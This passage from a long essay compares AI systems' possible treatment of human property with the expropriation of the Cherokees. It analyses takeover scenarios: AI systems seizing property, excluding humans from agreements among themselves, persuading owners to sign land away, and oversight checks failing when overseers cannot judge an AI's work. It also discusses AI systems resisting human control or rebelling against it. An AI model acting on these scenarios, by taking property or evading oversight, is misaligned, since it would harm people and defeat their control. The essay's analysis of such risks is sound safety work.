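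He asks why the rest of the United States doesn't take the property of Alaska, which he values at roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to allow it and would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would fear that "he may be next" and stop working and investing. In Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, the government seized industry and farm produce, and output collapsed.

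Assadi expects AI systems that own property to reason in the same way. Even if people did no useful work and lived on rents and dividends, a system that saw stronger systems seize people's property would have to consider that it will become obsolete too. This fills the gap in Hanson's comparison, because an AI system will never become human but may well become useless. The strongest systems might not be at risk themselves, but they would still need weaker systems to work for them, and those might strike or ask for higher wages.

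Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, questioned Assadi in the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Filan pointed out that people do not respect the property of much less intelligent animals, or even their lives. Assadi replied that people can understand an offer, whereas an ant cannot. He gave the example of a man selling ice cream on a beach, who may never understand how Amazon is organized, yet Amazon does not take his property. He added the condition that both parties must have "originated in the same system of property rights".

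He accepts that his argument fails if one AI system, or a closely coordinated group, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and needs nobody else. In the post he guesses that there is a 5 to 10 percent chance of runaway improvement in AI software. He told Filan he guessed that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or slavery was also about 5 to 10 percent if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

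### Jefferson, Jackson and partial expropriation

The removal of the Cherokees is an obvious problem for Assadi, since a stronger society took a weaker one's land and went on to prosper. He answers that removal was not in the interest of the United States. He says Jefferson meant to teach the Indians modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could part with the rest without harm. Assadi calls this a "semi-coerced sale" and thinks it was working, especially with the Cherokees. In his view, Jackson abandoned the policy out of racism and because the government lacked the police to keep settlers out. Other Native nations then had good reason to distrust the United States, and their distrust made the later wars worse.

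Assadi says he is no expert on this history, and he draws the contrast too sharply. Jefferson's plan relied on debt and allowed for nations to move across the Mississippi. It worked with the Cherokees only while they were willing to sell. Once they refused, federal officials had to choose between breaking the 1802 promise to Georgia and breaking their treaties with the Cherokees.

Removal was expensive. The Second Seminole War (1835–1842), which the United States fought to move the Seminoles out of Florida, killed about 1,500 American servicemen and cost at least $30 million by the usual estimates. It is harder to show that the lost trust did the United States much harm, since nations farther west went on signing treaties for another thirty years, usually because they had no better choice. The federal government paid for the treaty and the soldiers, while Georgians got the Cherokees' farms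 through the lottery. Removal may therefore have been an excellent bargain for Georgia, which had pressed for it, even if it was a bad one for the United States.

Filan replied to Assadi that property rights are hard to restore once somebody has broken them, and that one breach may set off others. He imagined that each AI system might have a 0.5 percent chance of seizing some human property. With 200 such systems acting independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 percent. Assadi relies on there being many kinds of AI, but each additional kind also adds to the chance that one of them will start seizing property. Assadi found the possibility "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AI systems might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers. Filan answered that the United States would have had a hard time policing Andrew Jackson.

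Filan also asked whether taking part of a weaker party's property might be rational even where taking all of it is not. Assadi agreed and called Jefferson's policy "economically rational", but added that he was not saying it was just. He thought that if people denied AI systems all rights and then fought a war with them, people might end up like the Cherokees, getting less than they were supposed to, "but we still get something".

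This concession makes the argument much weaker than its opening suggests. Fear of being next may deter a total seizure, which would frighten every owner at once. It does less to prevent a long series of forced bargains, each too small to alarm other owners. Most Native land east of the Mississippi was lost this way before removal began. Assadi thinks this kind of loss is quite different from what people usually mean by AI risk, and he is right that it is far better than extinction. But it would still matter a good deal to anyone hoping to live on rents for centuries.

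### A law among AI systems

Simon Lermen, another AI safety researcher, doubts that human property would survive. In his view, property rights always rest on somebody's power to enforce them, and AI much stronger than people would overturn the present balance of power. He concedes that many AI systems might find it useful to recognize one another's property, as countries find international law useful. But he thinks people would be no more party to that arrangement than dogs are to human contracts.

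The discovery rule, as Marshall described it in 1832, was a property arrangement among European governments, and the people who lived in America were not party to it. The strong can therefore keep an orderly system of property among themselves while taking from the weak, and that system may even make the taking easier.

Lermen also thinks that AI systems could respect property in name and still get people to sign it away through legally binding agreements. Nobody would have to break the law, and the other AI systems would see only valid sales. The Choctaws' debts and the signatures at New Echota show how much a stronger party can acquire with documents that its own courts will uphold.

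The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Lermen was too quick to rule the possibility out, though he treats it as only one scenario among many. He agreed that nobody will keep anything if AI turns out misaligned. But developers now train their models to follow a specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave. He expects future specifications to still require models to serve their users, obey national law and defer to some corporate board, and the government will probably gain a say as well. Developers may have little time to change this before AI far surpasses people. The officials and executives in charge would mostly be rich and have a stake in the existing order, so money and property could carry over into the new one.

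Lermen answered that the specifications were written for chatbots, and that training a model to comply in familiar situations does not ensure that it will comply when it could take over. Alexander acknowledged that no current alignment method is reliable in every situation, and he was describing what success might look like. His argument for property differs from Assadi's. AI systems would respect it because people had trained them to obey the law, whether or not doing so benefited the systems, and owners would be as secure as the law itself. The Cherokees had federal law on their side in 1832, but the officials responsible for enforcing it wanted them removed.

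### Did the settlers fear for their own land?

If Assadi is right about how owners react to expropriation, Americans who watched the removals should have become less confident of their own titles, but there is little sign that they did. Federal land sales reached about 20 million acres in 1836, by far the most up to that time, and the Senate approved the Treaty of New Echota the same year. Much of the buying was speculation on borrowed money, which collapsed in the panic of 1837, but the buyers would not have borrowed to buy land from the government if they had expected it to take the land back.

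The settlers were right to be calm, because the law had put their land in a different category. They held it by grant from a state or the United States, while the Cherokees held theirs by occupancy. Owners fear being next only if they think they belong to the same group as the victim. When Georgia took Joseph Vann's plantation, a white planter in the next county could be sure that the law used against Vann did not apply to him. *Fletcher v. Peck* and *Johnson v. M'Intosh* had made settlers' titles more secure while weakening those of Native nations.

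Other Native nations did belong to that group, and they had good reason to be afraid. The Choctaws, Creeks, Chickasaws and Seminoles all lost their eastern land in the same decade. But except for the Seminoles, they could do little to make removal difficult, and people's fears don't protect anyone if those people can't make it difficult to take the land.

Joining the stronger society's system did not save the Cherokees either. They had taken up farming, written law and litigation, and they understood American property law far better than Assadi's ice cream seller understands Amazon. Farming may even have hurt them, because it gave them less reason to sell their land.

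Assadi's common-origin condition is meant to deal with cases like this. Native nations and Europeans began with separate systems of property, whereas AI systems would start inside the human one, earning wages and buying shares under human laws. His closest parallel to what AI pessimists fear is Tasmania, where British colonists suddenly met a much smaller society with far simpler tools and, on his account, no authorities to negotiate with.

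This argument has some merit, because if an AI system bought its land from a person, a rule that people had never owned land would also void the AI system's title. American settlers did not face that risk, because Marshall traced their titles to the Crown and not to the Native sellers. But Marshall chose to do so. Many colonists had also bought their land from Native nations, and none lost a farm because of his choice. AI systems that controlled the courts or the land registry could do much the same by confirming every title that an AI system held on a certain date and cancelling the others, although the titles' common origin would make the distinction more awkward.

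Assadi's other answer is that there would be no obvious division between AIs and humans if many kinds of AI worked in organizations that also included people. He argues that giving AI systems rights would make "AIs vs. humans" a less natural division, and that conflicts would be more likely to arise between mixed groups. American history offers him some support, since Native nations did best while rival powers competed for their trade and their help in war. But after 1815 no rival in the East had a use for them. People would likewise need something that competing AI systems still wanted, so they would again depend on trade, which Assadi hoped to avoid.

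Assadi's point about obsolescence is better, because an AI system may well expect a newer model to replace it, whereas Georgia's settlers never expected to become Cherokee. If AI systems took property from the useless, each would be helping to set a rule that would one day apply to itself. They could avoid this by taking property only from humans, since none of them will ever be human. Assadi's argument depends on that distinction being hard to draw, but Georgia's legislators drew a similar one between settlers and Cherokees without much trouble.

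### Whether an AI system can own anything now

No country appears to let an AI system own property in its own name. Salib and Goldstein write that under current law, AI systems have no rights or duties and belong to whoever creates them. A model can manage an investment account, but the money belongs to a person or a company.

Several American states have gone further and barred AI from legal personhood by statute. Idaho was first, in 2022. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the bill's sponsor warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves, and the law denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* adds Tennessee, but in June 2026 The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness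 Without an Exit* still listed it among the states with pending bills.

These laws affect property because legal persons have the right to own it. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI. The bill defined legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other legal person, such as a corporation. More recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin expressly bar AI systems from owning property. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill on AI consciousness and personhood by 94 votes to 2.

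*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* identifies the sponsors' main motives as religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep people accountable for the harm that AI does. Accountability is a serious concern, because a company might otherwise blame its own software and leave a victim to sue a defendant with no money. But if Assadi, and Salib and Goldstein, are right, the bans also give up a way to protect people, because they write into law the division between humans and AI systems that Assadi most wants to avoid.

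The Regulatory Review complains that the laws close the question permanently, but a legislature can repeal its own statutes. The laws also have little practical effect for now. Assadi himself would not give property to a model like Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. He would wait for AI systems whose desires persist from one situation to the next.

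## Rights held at the pleasure of AI systems

If Assadi is right and AI systems far stronger than people leave human property alone, people would still own their houses and shares, but only because the systems kept allowing it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a similar future to Life magazine in 1970. "Once the computers got control," he said, "we might never get it back." He said people would "survive at their sufferance", and with luck the computers might keep them as pets.

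To hold something at sufferance is to hold it only as long as a stronger party allows. Property lawyers use the phrase more narrowly, for a tenant who stays on after his lease has ended. If Brown's lease on Ames's farm runs out in June and he is still there in July, Ames can have him removed at any time.

Minsky did not think computers had to be malicious for this to happen. The researchers Darrach (1970) interviewed expected governments to hand over more and more economic and military planning because computers did it faster. Minsky said that switching off a system that ran a country's whole economy would be "like cutting off its food supply". Programmers could tell a computer to check its decisions for their value to people, but a computer that could write its own programs might cancel the instruction.

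### Why a kind master is still a master

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that people should not want to depend on that kind of luck. Many researchers hope to make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, "friendly", so that it will care about human interests. Sparrow thinks they neglect the power that even a friendly superintelligence would have over people.

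He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived the Roman republic's idea that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with him at will. This is stricter than the more familiar view that a person is free if nobody stops him from doing what he wants. In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, Pettit recalled the Romans' example of a slave with a kind and gentle master. The slave is not free even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any moment.

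In the definition Sparrow quotes, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts removing, replacing, or misrepresenting an option as interference, as well as credibly threatening to do so. By that test, Andrew Jackson interfered with the Choctaws at Doak's Stand without using military force. Interference is arbitrary if the party interfering does not have to consider the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. An earlier version of the definition, quoted in *Digital Domination* (2025), uses "with impunity and at will" instead of "on an arbitrary basis". Taxes interfere with people too, but in a working democracy taxpayers can challenge them and vote the government out.

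Marshall compared the Cherokees to a ward and the United States to a guardian. The table applies Pettit's conditions to an ordinary guardian, to the United States in 1831 and to a friendly superintelligence.

| Condition | A child's guardian | The United States and the Cherokees, 1831 | A friendly superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to interfere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On an arbitrary basis | No, if a court can review his decisions and replace him | Yes, because the Nation could neither replace its guardian nor take it to court | Yes, if people cannot overrule it |
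| In choices the other could make | Few, because a young child can make few | Land, trade and government | Potentially any |

American history supports Sparrow's view that kindness is not enough. In 1826 John Quincy Adams's government set aside the treaty signed by the bribed Creek faction, but Jackson, who took office three years later, would not protect the Cherokees from Georgia. The treaty guaranteeing Cherokee land and the act against intruders were in force under both presidents, so the Cherokees' security depended on who won the election.

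Pettit accepts that power need not dominate people who can effectively contest its decisions. A friendly AI might therefore ask people what they want and then do it. Sparrow replies that governments listen partly because citizens can overthrow them. Writers on superintelligence, he adds, generally assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. He concludes that anyone who takes the risk seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

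Other philosophers doubt that an unused power takes away anyone's freedom. As Goldwater explains, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold that a slave's unfreedom depends on how likely the master is to interfere. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's reply to them leads to a dilemma. One way to resolve it would be to concede that domination does not limit the freedom of people who think it is in their best interests. On that view, someone happy to live under a friendly AI would be free.

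The value of property depends on how likely the owner is to keep it. Suppose Brown owns a farm that brings in $1,000 at the end of each year, and buyers discount future income at 5 percent a year. If his title is secure, the farm is worth $20,000. If he has a 1 percent chance each year of losing it to an AI system before he is paid, it is worth $16,500, and if the chance is 10 percent, only $6,000. On Carter and Kramer's view, Brown loses little freedom if the chance is 1 percent and much more if it is 10 percent. But the chance depends on the AI system's intentions, which he cannot see and can do little to change. In 1826 a Cherokee farmer could reasonably have thought the risk of losing his land was small.

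### An AI that could not want to do harm

Sparrow thinks an AI that merely never wants to harm people still dominates them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He thinks people would remain free if the AI's design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm them, but he doubts that such an AI would count as an agent, or that engineers could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also warns that fixed aims are dangerous if they turn out to be slightly wrong.

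*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) answers the doubt about agency well by pointing out that most people are incapable of a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, yet are still agents. Luck also notes that Pettit himself once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like creatures" could sustain a state without domination.

Luck mainly argues that domination may sometimes be acceptable. If Sparrow is right, people should also want God not to exist, however good God is, because God could interfere with them at will. Parents also dominate their children, usually for good reasons. Luck imagines a decadent humanity that sets out to destroy every other civilization in the galaxy, and he thinks an AI that could stop it would be better than one that could not. He thinks people should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could rightly stop them.

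Luck is right that freedom from domination is not the only thing that matters. But his argument depends on an AI that interferes only for the right reasons, and the people living under it would have to trust that its reasons were right. In *Lone Wolf*, the Supreme Court likewise trusted that Congress was acting in good faith, and the Kiowas lost their land. Luck does not claim that adults are in the position of children, and he is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

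An AI that could not want Brown's farm would leave him at least as secure as the law does now. But unless he or somebody he trusted could inspect its design, he would know only that it had left his farm alone so far.

### Checks that fail together

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines the institutions that usually keep power from becoming arbitrary. Rost imagines a superintelligence with limited authority under a constitution. Its mandate requires regular renewal by human institutions, which may suspend or dissolve the system at any time. He assumes that it sincerely tries to do its job.

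Legislators can check a central bank even when its reasoning is hard to follow. They can see whether inflation is near the target, question the bank's governor with help from their own economists, and eventually appoint somebody else. If one of these checks is weak, the others may hold. Rost argues that all of them depend on overseers who can judge the bank's work for themselves. If overseers could not judge an AI's work, the checks would all fail at once. People would keep a formal right to override the AI, but he considers that insufficient "if the practical capacity to exercise it is absent".

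He also expects the limits to erode lawfully. Legislators who saw the AI do one job well would give it another, each time by a proper vote, until they had little left to decide. Native nations lost most of their eastern land in the same piecemeal way.

Rost anticipates the objection that an entity nobody can understand was bound to fail a test drawn from democratic theory. He replies, fairly, that the same test gives varied results for real institutions. A more serious problem is that he calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is large enough to disable the checks, which makes it true almost by definition that the checks fail under a radical gap. He does not show that any real AI would be so far ahead of its overseers. He also considers only one AI, and accepts that several AI systems checking one another might do better.

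The Cherokees' experience suggests that a much smaller gap can be enough. Their leaders understood American law and Jackson's intentions well, but they could not make Georgia obey the Supreme Court.

### Brown's farm and the rules of 1823–1832

The rules Marshall's Court applied to Native land suggest how AI systems could dominate people through ordinary property law. Writers on AI have drawn some of the parallels: claimants who recognize only one another, rights that depend on somebody else's law, and remedies that nobody can enforce. This section extrapolates the others from the cases. Suppose Brown still owns his farm outright, in a country where AI systems run most businesses and public offices.

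In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. McIntosh*, Marshall wrote that the European powers had adopted the discovery rule to regulate their claims "as between themselves" (p. 573). AI systems might likewise agree that the first of them to supply a district with power and machinery would do all the business there. Lermen expects people to have no part in such arrangements. At first, Brown would lose only some of the competition to serve him. The danger is that the systems might come to treat the first supplier as the district's owner and Brown as an occupant, much as Marshall turned a right to buy land into title to it.

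Brown's deed would also be only as secure as the law behind it. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that people now decide whether AI systems count as legal persons. He asks whether humanity will "still control the pen" in the future, and whether AI systems will recognize people. He takes some comfort from the fact that, historically, the circle of legal persons "rarely shrinks". But it shrank in Georgia when the state's laws took away much of the Cherokees' standing in court.

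Next, the law might let Brown live on his farm and work it but sell it only to one approved buyer. Legislators could adopt this rule with good intentions, because a persuasive AI system might quickly talk Brown into giving up his farm. George III also cited fraud when he barred private purchases of Native land in 1763. But if the approved buyer were itself an AI system trying to acquire the land, the rule would protect Brown from other buyers but not from the one most likely to take advantage of him.

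An AI system might also manage Brown's money and advise him on whether to sell, while seeking the farm for its own power plant. The law ordinarily forbids a human trustee from buying trust property for himself. Rost finds trusteeship the most promising theory for government by AI because people can have a trustee they did not choose. But he notes that they must be able to end the arrangement. The Cherokees could not end theirs with the United States, which claimed title to their land.

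If Brown thought that an AI system had cheated him, he would need a court. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia*, Marshall told the Cherokees that if they had rights, "this is not the tribunal in which those rights are to be asserted" (p. 20). Brown could have a court that would hear him but struggle to find a defendant. Where the law denies legal personhood to AI, he would have to sue the company behind the system. If that company had closed or lost control of the system, there might be nobody to pay him.

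Or Brown might win his case and still not get his farm back. Samuel Worcester spent another ten months in prison after the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in his favour. Chesterman observes that licences, liability and penalties all depend on the state being able to compel obedience. A judge might order an AI system to return Brown's farm and then find that the land register, the banks and the sheriff's office all relied on that system. Officials might still be able to switch it off but decide not to, for the reason Minsky gave in 1970.

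The table suggests an early sign of each development, along with an innocent explanation for it.

| Feature of the law | Possible early sign | Why it might mean little |
|---|---|---|
| Powers recognize only one another's claims | AI systems divide up land or electricity under rules that give human owners no way to object | Companies already make private agreements among themselves |
| Title depends on the stronger party's law | An automated land register becomes final, and no human judge may correct it | Some countries already treat the register as nearly conclusive, to save the cost of checking old deeds |
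| Use without free sale | New limits on selling apply to people but not to AI-run companies | Housing cooperatives and family trusts restrict sales too |
| One permitted buyer | AI-run buyers pay people much less for land than they pay one another | Small plots cost more per acre to buy and combine |
| The guardian is a rival claimant | Systems that manage people's assets buy those assets themselves, with no independent valuation | Banks have conflicts of interest too, and clients may have agreed to them |
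| No court with jurisdiction | Judges dismiss more claims because no person or company is answerable for an AI system | Legislators may soon fill the gap |
| A judgment no one enforces | Officials ignore a court order because stopping an AI system would be too disruptive | Governments also hesitate to shut down banks and power companies |

The price difference is probably the most useful sign, because anyone with sales records can measure it. There was a similar gap between what the United States paid for Native land and what it charged settlers. An unenforced court order would be clearer evidence, but by then it might be too late to do much. Most of the signs could appear while people still owned everything they had before. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, the computer scientist David Duvenaud discusses how property rights could erode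 gradually in this way.

### Occupancy and mere sufferance

Native nations in 1823 had considerably more than possession at sufferance, because their right of occupancy could in principle defeat the claim of even a settler who held fee title, while a tenant at sufferance has no such defence against the owner.

A right's strength depends on whom it can be enforced against. The Hualapais could enforce their occupancy against a railroad but not against Congress. After *Tee-Hit-Ton*, a tribe whose right Congress had not recognized occupied its land almost at Congress's sufferance.

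Brown might be in much the same position. The courts might protect his farm from his neighbours and from weaker AI systems, but not from the strongest ones. He could sue trespassers and get the police to remove burglars, so he wouldn't learn from daily life how weak his title was. The fact that ordinary property law still worked would therefore be only weak evidence that people's property was safe from AI.

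Sparrow's claim that superintelligent AI would make people its slaves obscures differences in how dominated they would be. Luck notes that for Pettit, freedom from domination comes in degrees. Brown would be better off if an AI system had to pay him full value for his farm than if it could take the farm for nothing, and better off still if it also needed his consent. These distinctions mattered a great deal to the Sioux, who were entitled to more than a century of interest because their title had been recognized.

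### Where the comparison breaks down

People are in the stronger position now because they build, train and own AI systems and write the laws under which the systems operate. The Cherokees, by contrast, had no part in educating Georgia's legislators. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) describes constant human supervision as the central goal of all alignment methods, which are meant to make AI pursue the aims people intend. On its account, AI systems are now closer than people to the Native nations' position, and an advanced system that grew tired of human control might rebel. This assumes that an AI would resent supervision, but training might prevent that resentment.

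People wrote the law before AI systems existed, but this may be less of an advantage than it seems. Native nations had the first laws and title in North America, but these did not protect them once another government's courts decided whose law counted. People's main advantage is the chance to shape the goals of AI systems, though they may not do it well. No Native nation had a comparable chance with the settlers.

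AI systems may also have different goals from settlers. Settlers wanted the soil Native nations lived on, whereas an AI system might aim only to finish the work people gave it and have no use for Brown's farm. But it could seek more land than settlers did. The Hualapais kept some of their country partly because it was dry and nobody else wanted it, and a system that needed solar power might seek the desert most of all.

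Some people in the settlers' own society objected to what the settlers were doing. Marshall thought a conqueror could not ignore public opinion without "injury to his fame, and hazard to his power" (p. 590), though he refused Native nations the protection that public opinion usually gave the conquered. Missionaries and many members of Congress opposed the Cherokees' removal and nearly stopped the removal treaty. AI systems might have no public opinion, or they might have learned so much from human moral argument that they would take it more seriously than Georgia did.

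Finally, Native nations survived. The Cherokee Nation today has a government and more than 400,000 citizens, the Creeks won recognition of their reservation in *McGirt*, and the Menominees persuaded Congress to restore their nation. They succeeded partly because they kept their own institutions through the worst years, and partly because later judges and legislators were willing to listen. These successes came generations too late for most of the people who lost land, but they show that a people can recover some of its rights even while living under a power able to end them.

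People would begin with more than the Cherokees had in 1831, including armies and recognized states. But they have no common government that could refuse an offer on everyone's behalf. An AI system that wanted Brown's district could do as Harrison did in Indiana and start with whichever of Brown's neighbours was most willing to sell.
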